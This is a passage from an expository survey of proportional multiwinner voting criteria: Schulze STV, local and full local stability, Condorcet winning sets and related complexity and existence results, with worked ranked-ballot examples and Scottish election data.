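With links measured by margins, as before, the path from {A, B} through {B, D} and {C, D} to {A, D} has margins of 15, 18 and 18, so its strength is 15. The strongest path back is the direct link from {A, D} to {A, B}, with a margin of 3. {A, B} therefore ranks above all three committees that include D. The election ends in a tie among {A, B}, {B, C} and {A, C}, so D gets no seat. Schulze STV with margins fails all three criteria here.

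The 2011 version of the method avoids this problem because it measures a link's strength by the winning committee's score alone. The link from {A, D} to {A, B} then has a strength of 102, and no path back is stronger than 99.

The same reasoning proves that version in general. Suppose a solid coalition of more than x quotas supports T, and a committee includes only j members of T, where j is less than x. When the committee faces another member of T, its k − j members outside T can get votes only from people outside the coalition. These people number fewer than k + 1 − x quotas, and k − j is at least k + 1 − x, so the committee scores less than a quota. The committee that wins the contest scores at least a quota, so it must include all j + 1 members of T in the contest. Every path from the first committee back to the winner includes a step from j members of T to j + 1, and that step is worth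 less than a quota. The first committee therefore cannot win.

A shorter version of the argument shows that the 2011 method elects every Condorcet candidate in the 2011 sense. Any link from a committee without such a candidate to one with the candidate is worth less than a quota, while the reverse link is worth at least a quota.

The gap probably matters little in practice. In all 66 elections from Tideman's collection, Schulze STV with margins gave every Condorcet winner a seat. Schulze STV also elects all the Condorcet winners whenever there are k of them. Their committee beats all its neighbours, so every path into it ends with a defeat, and a chain of wins leads from it to any other committee. But if there are fewer than k, a program that discards committees without a Condorcet winner to save time may change the result.

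### Informal Smith sets of committees

Electowiki contributors have suggested other ways to extend the Smith set to committees. These are sketches based on small examples, without agreed definitions or proofs.

Electowiki's *Condorcet PR* starts from the idea that a quota of voters that shows up in pairwise comparisons should get representation, even if those voters do not form a solid coalition. Its first example has two seats and two separate groups of 25 voters. In one group, 11 voters rank A B C, nine rank C B A, and five rank B first with A and C tied. The other group votes the same way on D, E and F. The article suggests electing B and E, who each beat both rivals within their own group.

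Schulze's Condorcet criterion does not require this when STV decides the contests. B loses to A and C when those three stand, because B has only five first preferences. But {B, E} beats each challenger individually, so the informal idea is closer to Hill's test than to Schulze's.

Another example has 40 voters and two seats. Eight voters rank D A B C, seven rank B C A D and five rank C B A D. The other 20 rank A′, B′, C′ and D′ in the same pattern. Electowiki's *Algorithmic Asset Voting* takes the Smith set to be the nine committees with one member from {A, B, C} and one from {A′, B′, C′}. D and D′ have the most first preferences, but 12 of the 20 voters in each group rank D or D′ last.

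Schulze's Smith criterion gives the same nine committees under STV, since any of A, B and C wins a seat when standing without the other two. B beats A by 12 to 8 and C by 15 to 5, so the three are not a cycle, although the article describes them as one. B wins every three-way contest, as does B′, so Schulze's Condorcet criterion leaves only {B, B′}.

The article compares two committees by imagining negotiations in which voters move their votes to get the best result they can. It acknowledges that a third committee may win such a comparison. Suppose 51 voters support party A and 20 support party B in an election for five seats. If a committee of five A candidates is compared with a committee of one B candidate and four unpopular candidates, the winners are four A candidates and the B candidate. So "beats" is no longer a relation between two committees, and the usual definition of a Smith set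 does not apply.

Electowiki's *Schulze STV* proposes linking neighbouring committees and finding the Smith set by following wins and ties from one committee to the next. Any Condorcet method could then choose a committee from that set.

This Smith set does not guarantee proportional representation. In the 300-voter election, it contains all six committees, including the three that leave out D. This is because {A, B} beats {B, D} and {A, D} beats {A, B}, and the same holds when A, B and C are rotated.

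The election also shows that CPO-STV can violate Droop proportionality even if its rule for cycles chooses only from the Smith set of committees, a condition that Electowiki suggests is necessary. Under CPO-STV's comparisons, all six committees are again in the Smith set. {A, B}'s worst loss is by 36 votes, to {C, D}, while each committee that includes D loses to another committee with D by 66⅔ votes. So if min-max chooses from the Smith set, D gets no seat.

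## Local stability: no quota of voters prefers an outsider to the whole committee

Schulze's criterion depends on the counting method used to decide the small contests. In their work on Gehrlein's committees, where every winner beats every loser, Aziz and colleagues proposed a condition that depends only on the ballots and a quota. A group of voters blocks a committee if it is larger than a Droop quota, n/(k+1), and all its voters prefer the same outsider to every member of the committee. A committee is locally stable if no group blocks it.

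The 49–49–2 election has 49 ACB ballots, 49 BCA ballots and 2 CAB ballots, with two seats and a quota of 33⅓. Only the two CAB voters prefer C to both A and B, so {A, B} is locally stable. The 49 BCA voters block {A, C} because they prefer B to both members, and the 49 ACB voters block {B, C} because they prefer A to both members. Local stability therefore selects {A, B}, as Droop proportionality does, and excludes C, the Condorcet winner.

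With one seat, the quota is half the votes, and a blocking group is a majority that prefers some rival. The locally stable candidate is therefore the Condorcet winner or, if there are ties, anyone who never loses a head-to-head contest. If exactly half the voters could block, a tie would also disqualify a candidate. Aziz and colleagues describe these two cases the wrong way round. Under the Hare quota, n/k, a candidate for a single seat would be blocked only if every voter preferred the same rival.

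### Majorities and quotas

Aziz and colleagues compare their two conditions on seven ballots for two seats. Three voters rank the candidates ABC and four rank them CBA. The quota is 2⅓, so three voters are enough to block a committee.

| Committee | Outsider | Voters who prefer the outsider to both members | Locally stable | Gehrlein-stable |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| {A, B} | C | 4 | No | No |
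| {A, C} | B | 0 | Yes | No |
| {B, C} | A | 3 | No | Yes |

B beats A by four votes to three, so Gehrlein's condition rules out {A, C}. But the four voters who prefer B to A already have their favourite, C, on that committee. Under local stability, their preference for B over A doesn't count against {A, C}, because they prefer C to B.

Whether a committee is stable depends on the size of the quota as well as on how many voters prefer an outsider to every member. In Calver and colleagues' election with 61 voters, C beats both B and D head to head, but only the 21 voters who rank C first prefer C to both. Calver and colleagues require a majority to block a committee, however many seats there are, so {B, D} passes their test. The Droop quota for two seats is 20⅓, so under that quota the 21 voters block {B, D}.

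Scriven and Kohli (2026), in *Coalitions, Stability, and Majority Jackpots*, treat the two conditions as cases of one definition. A group may object if it contains at least a fraction p of the voters and they all rank one outsider above the same members, who make up more than a fraction 1 − r of the committee. With p = 1/2 and r = 1, half the voters can object to a single member, which gives strong Gehrlein stability. With r = 1/k, the objecting voters must all prefer the outsider to the whole committee, which gives local stability with p as the quota.

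Scriven and Kohli also consider intermediate settings, such as p = r = 1/2. In the ten-seat election where 1,000 voters split 501 to 499, this setting allows both Gehrlein's committee, c1 to c10, and the one that Droop proportionality requires, c1 to c5 with c16 to c20.

### Scores and single challengers

Local stability is closely related to Schulze's score N[S;b], the number of votes that every member of S can receive from voters who prefer that member to b. If the score is at least n/(k+1), the k members hold at least kn/(k+1) votes from such voters. At most n/(k+1) voters can then prefer b to every member of S, so no group can block S on behalf of b.

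The converse is false. With complete ballots, the score reaches the quota only if every subset of the committee has at least as many quotas of supporters against b as it has members. Local stability requires this only of the committee as a whole.

When ballots are complete, the winners of an STV count among k+1 candidates always score at least a quota against the loser, so a committee that passes Hill's single-challenger test is locally stable. A committee that beats every other under CPO-STV also passes Hill's test, so it is locally stable too. But a locally stable committee can fail the test. On Hill's four ballots AB, BC, CD and DA, {A, C} loses a seat to either B or D as the challenger. It is still locally stable, because only one voter prefers B to both members and only one prefers D, and the quota is 1⅓.

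### An election with too many claims

Some elections have no locally stable committee. This example, with 20 voters, eight candidates and five seats, is the smallest in a family given by Aziz and colleagues. Voters may rank the candidates not shown in any order.

| Voters | Ballot |
| --- | --- |
| 4 | A B |
| 4 | B A |
| 2 each | C D E, D E C and E C D |
| 2 each | F G H, G H F and H F G |

The Droop quota is 3⅓ and the Hare quota is 4, so four voters are enough to block under either. Suppose only C wins a seat from the trio C, D and E. The two DEC voters and the two ECD voters prefer E to C and rank the rest of the committee below C, so these four block the committee. If D is the only winner from the trio, four voters prefer C, and if E is the only one, four prefer D. Each trio therefore needs two seats.

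That leaves one seat for A and B. If A takes it, the four BA voters block the committee in favour of B, and if B takes it, the four AB voters block it in favour of A. The three groups together need six seats, but there are only five.

The trios cause the problem. Each has six supporters, fewer than two Droop quotas, so Droop proportionality guarantees each trio only one seat. It guarantees two seats to the eight supporters of A and B, and the fifth seat is open. Local stability requires more for the trios because the preferences of each trio's supporters form a majority cycle, so whichever single candidate they get, two-thirds of them prefer the same other candidate.

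With the Droop quota, one trio is enough to rule out a locally stable committee. Without F, G, H and their voters, 14 people elect three candidates, and the quota is 3½. The remaining trio still needs two seats, and so do A and B, but only three are available. The 300-voter election that exposed the gap in Schulze's proof also has no locally stable committee when two seats are filled. The quota there is 100. D's 102 first-choice supporters block every pair without D, and 132 voters block each pair that includes D. For example, 132 voters prefer C to both A and D.

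### Evenly spaced voters

Locally stable committees always exist if voters' preferences are single-peaked, the left-to-right pattern that Calver and colleagues study. To find one, Aziz and colleagues line the voters up from left to right by their favourite candidates. Let q be the smallest whole number above n/(k+1). The favourites of voters q, 2q, ..., kq get the seats. If some of these voters share a favourite, or there are fewer than kq voters, any other candidates may fill the spare seats.

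*Core-Stable Committees under Restricted Domains* (Pierczyński and Skowron, 2021) includes an election with 60 voters and two seats. The candidates stand in alphabetical order from left to right.

| Voters | Ballot |
| --- | --- |
| 18 | A B C D E |
| 7 | B C D E A |
| 5 | C D E B A |
| 16 | D E C B A |
| 14 | E D C B A |

The Droop quota is 20, so q is 21. Voter 21 ranks B first and voter 42 ranks D first, so the committee is {B, D}. Only an outsider's first-choice supporters prefer that outsider to both members, and they number 18 for A, 5 for C and 14 for E.

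Consider any outsider who stands between two neighbouring members, L on the left and R on the right. Everyone whose favourite is L or further left prefers L to the outsider, and everyone whose favourite is R or further right prefers R. So only voters strictly between two consecutive chosen places in the line can prefer the outsider to both, and there are at most q − 1 of them. If the outsider is to the right of every member, only voters after the last chosen place can prefer the outsider to the whole committee, and there are also fewer than q of them.

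The same choice works for single-crossing preferences, in which the voters can form a line such that, for any two candidates, everyone who prefers one stands on one side of everyone who prefers the other. Suppose a voter between places q and 2q prefers an outsider to every member. Voter q prefers a member, L, to the outsider. The preference between L and the outsider can switch only once along the line, and it switches between these two voters, so everyone from the start of the line up to voter q prefers L. By the same reasoning, everyone from voter 2q onwards prefers another member to the outsider. Again, at most q − 1 voters can prefer the outsider to the whole committee.

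Real voters rarely fit either pattern exactly, but the proofs are still useful because they show where the difficulty arises. A blocking group must come from one stretch of the line, so it can't draw members from across the electorate as E's supporters did in the trio.

### STV can elect a committee that voters block

STV does not always elect a locally stable committee when one exists. In Pierczyński and Skowron's election, the count goes as follows.

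| Stage | A | B | C | D | E | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First preferences | 18 | 7 | 5 | 16 | 14 | C drops out |
| After C's votes move | 18 | 7 | – | 21 | 14 | D takes a seat, surplus 1 |
| After D's surplus moves | 18 | 7 | – | 20 | 15 | B drops out |
| After B's votes move | 18 | – | – | 20 | 22 | E takes the second seat |

The 30 voters in the first three groups make up one and a half quotas, and all of them prefer C to both D and E. STV eliminates C and B before the large group behind A can transfer any votes to them. This failure occurs even though voters and candidates can be placed on a line so that everyone prefers nearer candidates to more distant ones. Pierczyński and Skowron know of no existing rule that always avoids such failures, even in elections of this kind.

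STV can also violate local stability when there is a compromise candidate. In the two-seat election where 28, 25, 24 and 23 voters rank A, B, C and D first and everyone ranks E second, STV elects A and B. The 47 supporters of C and D prefer E to both winners, and the quota is 33⅓. Every pair that includes E is locally stable, because no other candidate has more than 28 first preferences. No pair without E is stable, so local stability here requires electing E, the Condorcet winner, and CPO-STV does so.

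But CPO-STV can also fail local stability. In the 100-voter election where it elects C and D although A and B win every three-way contest, 34 voters prefer A to both C and D, which is more than the quota of 33⅓. Ordinary STV elects A and C, but 35 voters prefer B to both. The only locally stable pair is {A, B}, which Schulze STV and Sequential STV elect.

### A conflict with Droop proportionality

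No repair to the elimination rule can make STV satisfy local stability in every election where it is possible. Here are 13 ballots for three seats, with a quota of 3¼:

| Voters | Ballot |
| --- | --- |
| 7 | A B C D E |
| 2 | C D E A B |
| 2 | D E C A B |
| 2 | E C D A B |

The seven voters who rank A and B on top make up more than two quotas (6½ voters), so Droop proportionality gives both A and B a seat. The other six make up more than one quota, so the third seat goes to C, D or E. Whichever wins, four of those six voters prefer another of the three to the whole committee, and they block it because four is more than a quota.

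The locally stable committees are A with any two of C, D and E. For example, {A, C, D} is stable because only two voters prefer E to all three members and nobody prefers B to all three. A rule that satisfies local stability must elect one of these committees, but they all violate Droop proportionality, so no rule can satisfy both criteria.

In this election Droop proportionality is easier to defend than local stability. Seven of the 13 voters agree completely, and local stability would give them one seat out of three. Under local stability, a voter counts as represented once the committee includes one candidate whom that voter prefers to the outsider, so A's supporters have no grounds to demand B as well. The trio's supporters get two seats because they disagree about who is best.

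Local stability might still be useful as a weaker requirement, that a rule elect a stable committee if there is one among those that satisfy Droop proportionality. That would settle the election with E, where no candidate has a quota.

Several newer proportionality conditions for ranked ballots also differ from local stability. One is Rank-PJR+, which applies when all the voters in a group large enough for x seats place the same losing candidate among their top r choices. It requires that at least x winners each be among the top r choices of someone in the group. Zilberstein, Martins and Berker (2026), in *MILP the Gap*, used a computer search over all possible mixtures of ballots, which covers electorates of any size. For Rank-PJR+ and two related conditions, they found the smallest elections in which a committee satisfies the condition but not local stability, or the reverse.

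### One good member is enough

Local stability ignores voters' second representatives. This is clearest when everyone ranks the candidates in the same order, because a committee is then locally stable exactly when it includes the best candidate, whoever fills the other seats. The best candidate and the k − 1 worst therefore form a locally stable committee. Its Schulze score against the second-best candidate is zero, because nobody prefers the worst candidates to the second-best.

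In the election with 1,000 voters, a locally stable committee must include c1 and c20, the favourites of the two groups. Any eight of the other 18 candidates can fill the remaining seats, so 43,758 committees are locally stable, while Droop proportionality allows only one.

Aziz and colleagues therefore define a stronger condition, full local stability, which allows larger groups to propose several candidates at once. Let T be a set of x candidates. A voter prefers T to the committee if T dominates the voter's x favorite committee members in Kaymak and Sanver's place-by-place sense, with at least one strict improvement. A group blocks the committee if it is larger than x Droop quotas and everyone in it prefers T. A committee is fully locally stable if no group blocks it for any x from 1 to k. The case x = 1 is ordinary local stability.

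Their example has 16 voters, four seats and three parties with four candidates each:

| Voters | Ballot begins |
| --- | --- |
| 8 | X1 X2 X3 X4 |
| 4 | Y1 Y2 Y3 Y4 |
| 4 | Z1 Z2 Z3 Z4 |

The quota is 3.2 votes, and each party's leading candidate has more than that. Ordinary local stability therefore requires electing X1, Y1 and Z1 but allows anyone to take the fourth seat, even Y4. Under full local stability, X's eight voters can block any committee without X2 by proposing {X1, X2}, because they exceed two quotas (6.4 votes). The only fully locally stable committee is {X1, X2, Y1, Z1}, which matches the parties' shares of the vote.

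Full local stability implies Droop proportionality. Suppose a solid coalition of more than x quotas ranks a set of at least x candidates above all others, but the committee contains only j < x of them. The coalition can propose those j members and one more candidate from the set. Each voter in the coalition keeps the same j representatives and replaces the next-best member, who is outside the set, with someone better. The proposal has j + 1 ≤ x candidates, so the coalition is large enough to block the committee. Ordinary local stability guarantees only the first seat, by the same argument with j = 0.

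In the 13-voter election, three committees are locally stable but none is fully locally stable. Aziz and colleagues point out that a condition on committees restricts a voting rule only in elections where some committee meets it. A rule could elect a fully locally stable committee whenever one exists and still elect C, D and E here, which would leave the majority with no seat. Droop proportionality in every election therefore has to be a separate requirement. The two requirements are compatible because every fully locally stable committee satisfies Droop proportionality.

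Pierczyński and Skowron show that fully locally stable committees exist for all single-peaked and single-crossing preferences if a group needs a full Hare quota for each candidate it proposes. They study the core, a concept from cooperative game theory. A committee is in the core if no group can use its share of the seats to elect candidates that all its members prefer. In their version, voters compare committees lexicographically from the top. Any proposal that improves on the committee place by place is also a lexicographic improvement, so a committee safe from lexicographic objections is fully locally stable for the Hare quota. They also prove that the core can be empty for a somewhat wider class of preferences.

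### Approval ballots

Stability is harder to achieve with ranked ballots than with approval ballots, on which voters mark the candidates they find acceptable. With approval ballots, a voter prefers a proposal only if it contains more approved candidates than the committee. Becker, Greger and Peters (2026), in *Existence of the Core in Approval-Based Committee Elections*, proved that a committee in the core always exists for both the Droop and Hare quotas. This settled the main open question about approval elections for committees, and a computer has checked the proof for the Hare quota.

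The rule finds a committee and a set of imaginary payments. Each voter has one unit of money to divide between approved winners and a reserve. The reserve must be at least as large as any single payment the voter makes. No winner receives more than a quota, and the supporters of any loser together hold less than a quota in reserve.

Suppose every voter in a group prefers a proposed set of candidates to the committee. Let each of them pay the usual amount to every approved winner in the set and their whole reserve to every approved newcomer. Each voter approves more candidates in the set than on the committee, so each pays at least one unit in total. But each candidate in the set receives at most a quota, and each newcomer receives less, so the group is too small to be entitled to the set.

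There is no such guarantee with ranked ballots, because a voter who already has a representative can still prefer another candidate. If the six voters who support C, D and E in the 20-voter election approved all three instead of ranking them, one seat would satisfy them all, and they would be too few to claim a second.

### The work of finding a stable committee

It is easy to check whether a committee is locally stable by counting, for each outsider, the ballots that rank that candidate above every member. Aziz and colleagues prove that deciding whether a locally stable committee exists is NP-complete, as it is for weakly Gehrlein-stable committees.

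The proof starts from the problem of deciding whether, in a network where every point has exactly three links, t points can be chosen so that every link has a chosen point at one or both ends. Each point becomes a candidate, and each link between U and V becomes two voters, one who ranks U first and V second and one who ranks V first and U second. Trios like C, D and E fill all but t of the seats, and the numbers are chosen so that four voters can block a committee but three can't.

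Suppose U and V are linked and neither wins a seat. Three voters rank U first, one for each of U's links, and a fourth ranks V first and U second. These four voters make up a quota and all prefer U to the whole committee, so they block it. If the winners instead cover every link, each link's voters have their first or second choice on the committee, and no outsider has more than three supporters, which is less than a quota. A locally stable committee therefore exists exactly when t points can cover the network.

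Aziz and colleagues prove that checking whether a given committee is fully locally stable is coNP-complete. The problem remains hard when the number of seats is small compared with the number of voters and candidates. They leave open how hard it is to find a fully locally stable committee, but expect it to be harder than checking one.

### Local stability in Scottish elections

These results matter little for a typical council ward, which has at most nine candidates and four seats, and therefore at most 126 possible committees. In *Proportional Representation in Practice*, Bardal, Brill and colleagues (2025) found a locally stable committee in each of 1,070 Scottish council elections. They used the Hare quota for this test and for counting solid coalitions, so fewer groups could block a committee than under the Droop quota.

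Local stability also excludes more committees than the guarantee to solid coalitions does:

| Condition (Hare quota) | Elections where it rules out some committee | Elections where it rules out more than half |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Proportionality for solid coalitions | 776 | 275 |
| Local stability | 1,061 | 650 |

In the second ward of Midlothian in 2012, seven candidates stood for three seats. All 35 possible committees satisfied proportionality for solid coalitions under the Hare quota, but only 12 were locally stable. Part of this difference comes from the choice of quota. Milligan, a Labour candidate, had 1,574 first preferences, which is below the Hare quota of 1,711 but above the Droop quota of 1,283. Droop proportionality would therefore guarantee Milligan a seat and leave 15 possible committees. Local stability did not narrow the choice to a single committee in any of the elections.

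Bardal and colleagues then asked how small a blocking group each committee could withstand. For each election, they lowered the threshold until only the most resistant committee was left, and compared it with the winners under several rules. Scottish STV elected a committee with the best possible resistance in 829 elections, Meek's version in 754, and sequential ranked-choice voting in 459. A committee can fall short of the best without a whole quota of voters objecting to it, so the remaining elections are not necessarily violations of local stability.

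The simplest rule they tried did best, with 935 elections. It seats the k candidates with the most first preferences and transfers no votes. Bardal and colleagues attribute this result to the measure itself, because the strongest objection to a committee usually comes from people whose first choice lost. Although 58 per cent of voters ranked fewer candidates than there were seats, short ballots don't seem to explain the result, because the rule still did best when they filled in the missing preferences using longer ballots that began the same way.

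## Condorcet winning sets: what can be guaranteed in every election

Some elections have no locally stable committee, so a condition that every election can meet must allow larger groups of objectors. In 2011 Edith Elkind, Jérôme Lang and Abdallah Saffidine proposed half the electorate as the limit. A set of candidates is a Condorcet winning set if, for each candidate outside the set, at most half the voters prefer that candidate to every member. A Condorcet winner is a Condorcet winning set with one member.

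They also let the threshold vary. In a θ-winning set, for each outsider, more than a share θ of the voters prefer at least one member to that outsider. Setting θ to one half gives the Condorcet winning set. Local stability for k seats sets θ at about k/(k+1), which leaves at most a Droop quota of objectors. (Authors differ on ties. Some allow exactly half the voters to object and others don't.)

The definition of a Condorcet winning set doesn't fix its size. Adding candidates to a winning set leaves it winning, so the question is how small a winning set can be guaranteed in every election.

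### Two members are not enough

Suppose an election has 15 voters and three parties, X, Y and Z, with five candidates each. Five voters rank the parties XYZ, five rank them YZX and five rank them ZXY. Within each group, one voter ranks every party's candidates in the order 1 2 3 4 5, the next in the order 2 3 4 5 1, and so on to 5 1 2 3 4.

Every pair of candidates loses to some outsider:

| Pair | Outsider | Voters who prefer the outsider to both |
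| --- | --- | --- |
| X1 and Y1 | X5 | 8 |
| Y1 and Z1 | Y5 | 8 |
| Z1 and X1 | Z5 | 8 |
| Two candidates from X | Anyone from Z | 10 |

Ten voters rank party X above party Y, and eight of them rank X5 above X1. Every other pair is equivalent to one of these four by rotation. Three members are enough here, because if the committee has one candidate from each party, at most four voters rank any given outsider above all three members.

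Four is still more than the Droop quota of 3¾ for three seats. A committee that leaves out a party altogether is also unstable, because the five voters who rank that party first prefer its candidates to every committee member. So this election has no locally stable committee of three, although it has many Condorcet winning sets of that size.

The construction extends to any k, with k+1 parties in a cycle, one group of voters starting from each party, and a large number of rotating candidates in every party. Zilberstein and colleagues report that every committee of k then leaves out a candidate whom nearly 2/(k+1) of the voters prefer to all its members.

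To see why, group each party that has no seat with the next party in the cycle that has one. This divides the k+1 parties into blocks, and since there are only k members, some block has more parties than members. If that block has one member, it has at least two parties, and the candidate just ahead of that member in the rotation has the support of almost everyone in at least two groups of voters. If the block has two or more members, it has at least two parties without a seat, and the last of these has the full support of at least two groups.

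So no theorem can guarantee a share below 2/(k+1), which is two Droop quotas. For three members that share is one half, which the construction approaches but does not reach.

### A bound that grows with the number of candidates

Elkind, Lang and Saffidine proved that every election with m candidates has a winning set of at most about log₂ m members. One can build such a set by first picking the candidate who beats or ties with the most others. Candidates on average beat or tie with at least half of the others, so this one does too. The next pick is made in the same way, after removing the first candidate and everyone they beat or tied with, and so on until no one is left. Each pick removes at least half of the remaining candidates, so nine picks are enough for 1,000 candidates and 19 for a million.

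This method gives more than the definition requires, because each outsider loses to or ties with one particular member, whereas a Condorcet winning set allows different voters to prefer different members to the outsider. No fixed set size guarantees this stronger property in every election. Song, Nguyen and Lin (2025), in *A Few Good Choices*, trace this to McGarvey's method for constructing test elections, since for any fixed size, some pattern of head-to-head results needs a larger set.

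A fixed bound does exist if the member needs only slightly less than half the votes against the outsider. With a threshold of 49 per cent, the better of two known proofs puts that bound at 3,927 members. Condorcet winning sets are much smaller because each objecting voter must prefer the outsider to every member.

### From 32 members to five

Elkind, Lang and Saffidine asked whether some fixed number of members is enough no matter how many candidates stand. The answer came from research on approximately stable committees, which a group can block only if it is several times larger than its proportional share.

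Jiang, Munagala and Wang proved in 2020 that every election has a committee of k such that, for each outsider, at most 16/k of the voters prefer that outsider to all the members. With 32 members this share is one half, so their result implies a Condorcet winning set of 32. (The number 16 is the factor in the guarantee, not the size of the set.)

*Six Candidates Suffice to Win a Voter Majority* (Charikar, Lassota and colleagues, 2024) next lowered the factor to 9.82. That factor alone would give a winning set of 20 members, but a sharper argument for small committees reduced the number to six. Song, Nguyen and Lin then proved that five suffice and halved the factor to 4.91.

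All of these proofs begin with a lottery over candidates. The earlier ones take it from the equilibrium of a two-player game. Song and colleagues take it from an imaginary market in which each voter has a random income and faces personal prices for the candidates, and a producer chooses the lottery that brings in the most revenue.

### The proof for five

Charikar, Ramakrishnan and Wang found a shorter version without the market, in *An Exposition of Five Candidates Suffice for a Majority* (2026). Suppose we have a lottery over the candidates. For each voter, we divide a scale from 0 to 1 into one stretch per candidate, ordered from least to most liked, with each stretch as long as that candidate's probability of being drawn. The bottom of a candidate's stretch is the chance that the voter prefers this candidate to one drawn from the lottery. Given a cutoff t between 0 and 1, we say that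 the voter ranks a candidate high if the candidate's whole stretch lies above t.

**Step 1.** For any t, there is a lottery such that each candidate is high for at most a share 1 − t of the voters. With the three ballots ABC, BCA and CAB, giving each candidate an equal chance works. Each voter's favourite occupies the stretch from ⅔ to 1, so at a cutoff of t = 0.6 each candidate is high for one voter in three, below the limit of 0.4.

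In general, we can start with any lottery, find the candidates who are high for the most voters, and move all the probability to them. This changes who is high, so repeating it might never settle, but Kakutani's fixed-point theorem guarantees that some lottery already contains only candidates who are high for the most voters. For a single voter, a candidate drawn from this lottery is high with probability at most 1 − t, because only a length of 1 − t lies above the cutoff. On average over the voters, the same bound holds, so the candidates in the lottery are high for at most a fraction 1 − t of the voters, and no other candidate is high for more.

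**Step 2.** We draw a committee of k candidates independently from this lottery. A candidate covers a voter if the top of the candidate's stretch on that voter's scale is above t. Each draw fails to cover a given voter with probability at most t, so all k draws fail with probability at most tᵏ. On average, the committee therefore leaves at most a share tᵏ of the voters uncovered, so at least one committee leaves no more than that share uncovered.

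**Step 3: count the objectors.** Suppose a voter prefers some outsider to the whole committee. If a member covers this voter, the outsider's stretch begins at or above the top of that member's stretch, so the outsider is high. Every objector is therefore either uncovered or ranks the outsider high, and the objectors' share is at most

1 − t + tᵏ.

This is smallest when t = k^(−1/(k−1)), which gives

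1 − (k−1)/k^(k/(k−1)).

For five members, the best cutoff is about 0.669. At most 33.1 per cent of the voters rank a given outsider high and at most 13.4 per cent are uncovered, so the total is at most 46.5 per cent. With four members, the total is 52.8 per cent, so the argument narrowly fails to guarantee a majority.

Since five members suffice, a computer can find a winning set by testing every set of five. There are 15,504 of these with 20 candidates and about 75 million with 100. This search doesn't use the lottery, so it doesn't matter that fixed-point theorems don't locate the fixed point.

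### How far this falls short of a quota

Local stability would require the share of objectors to be at most 1/(k+1).

| Members | Droop share 1/(k+1) | Share that no theorem can beat, 2/(k+1) | Share proved |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 0.250 | 0.500 | 0.615 |
| 4 | 0.200 | 0.400 | 0.528 |
| 5 | 0.167 | 0.333 | 0.465 |
| 9 | 0.100 | 0.200 | 0.325 |

With five members, nearly 2.8 Droop quotas of voters may still prefer one outsider to every member of the committee. With nine members, it is 3.25 quotas, so the guarantee gets weaker relative to the quota as the committee grows.

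For large committees it is better to choose the members in stages. The first stage draws a few candidates, as in the proof, and later stages choose the rest for the voters the first batch leaves uncovered. An outsider can be high for at most 1 − t of all voters, as before, but the later members also limit how many of the uncovered voters prefer that outsider to every member. Repeating this gives a committee of any size k such that, for each outsider, at most 4.91/k of the voters prefer that outsider to every member.

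The bound of 4.91/k for a committee of k members has the best constant factor known for ranked ballots. On a council of 100, it limits the objectors to 4.91 per cent of voters, while the Droop share is just under one per cent. The formula from the short proof gives 5.5 per cent for a council of that size, but it gives a lower limit than 4.91/k for every committee of up to 57 members. For five members, 4.91/k is 98 per cent, which guarantees almost nothing.

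A version of the theorem also covers groups that propose several candidates at once. Song and Nguyen (2026), in *Ordinal Lindahl Equilibrium for Voting*, let voters rank whole committees in any order, provided that no voter thinks a committee gets worse when it gains members. They prove that there is a committee of k candidates such that, for any proposal with x candidates, at most 6.24x/k of the voters prefer the proposal to the committee. The previous factor was 32. If voters compare committees lexicographically from the top, the result also gives an approximate form of full local stability, in which a group needs more than 6.24 Hare quotas for each candidate it proposes.

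They also show that a lower factor, 2, is always possible if the committee has to protect only 63 per cent of the voters, with no guarantee for the rest. A lottery over such committees can give every voter at least a 63 per cent chance of being protected, but the committee drawn may still leave up to 37 per cent of voters unprotected.

The rotating parties show that no factor below 2 can be guaranteed for ranked ballots. Becker and colleagues proved that a factor of 1 is always possible with approval ballots.

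### Whether three are enough

No known election needs a Condorcet winning set with more than three members. Charikar, Lassota and colleagues conjecture that three always suffice and, more generally, that 2/(k+1) is the true worst case for every k.

Zilberstein and colleagues tested this in a study originally titled *Is Four Enough?*. For a given number of candidates, their program searches for the mixture of ballots in which the best committee faces the most objectors.

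| Candidates | Worst case for the best pair | Worst case for the best trio |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 4 | 40.0% | 25.0% |
| 5 | 46.7% | 30.0% |
| 6 | 50.0% | 33.3% |
| 7 | 52.4% | 35.3% to 40.0% |
| 8 | 53.2% to 60.0% | 37.5% to 44.4% |

The table gives a range where the program ran out of time before finding the exact value. Two members always suffice with up to five candidates. With six, exactly half the voters may object, so whether two suffice depends on how ties are treated. With seven, two members may not be enough however ties are treated. Three members suffice in every election with up to eight candidates, and the share of voters who object stays well below half.

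With more than eight candidates, there are too many rankings to search this way. Another version of the search treats each candidate as an endless cycle of clones, like the parties in the 15-voter election. With up to six such types, the worst case for three members was exactly one half. This is decent evidence for the conjecture, though a counterexample might need many candidates who don't fall into such cycles.

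The same study proves the conjectured limit when nearly every candidate wins a seat, specifically when k+1 is at least eight-ninths of the number of candidates. Suppose ten candidates stand for eight seats. For any set of seven candidates, an outsider's support is the share of voters who rank that outsider above all seven. On each ballot, every group of eight candidates has exactly one member ranked above the other seven. Ten candidates form 45 such groups, so each ballot produces 45 of these cases, spread over the 120 possible sets of seven, an average of 0.375 per set. For some set of seven, the support of the three outsiders therefore adds up to at most 0.375. If those seven and the outsider with the most support are elected, neither of the other two can have support above 0.1875. This is below the conjectured limit of 0.222 but above the Droop share of 0.111.

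In late 2026, five was still the best upper bound on the size of the smallest Condorcet winning set in elections of any size, according to Colinot and Newman (2026), in *Elections, Fractional Dichromatic Number and Domination in Tournaments and Digraphs*. They restate the problem as one about a network with a point for every pairing of a candidate a with a majority A of the voters, and an arrow from (a, A) to (b, B) if everyone in A prefers a to b. If no single point has arrows to all of some k points, the candidates in those k points form a Condorcet winning set. If they did not, some majority A would prefer another candidate a to all of them, and the point (a, A) would have arrows to all k points.

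Each voter belongs to many of these majorities. The points for one voter's majorities contain no cycle, since every arrow between them follows that voter's ranking. Colinot and Newman prove that the original question is equivalent to a question about all networks covered in this way by cycle-free pieces, with every point in more than half of the pieces by weight. Graph theorists can therefore look for a proof or a counterexample without considering ballots.

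OpenAI's AI system GPT-Astra found a bound for tournaments, the networks in which an arrow joins every two points. Other researchers improved the argument, and Colinot and Newman turned it into a new proof of the 4.91/k guarantee. The new proof did not lower the factor 4.91 or the bound of five candidates. ChatGPT also produced an argument, which Colinot and Newman call inelegant, that two points are always enough for tournaments of the relevant kind, so a counterexample to the conjecture would have to come from other networks.

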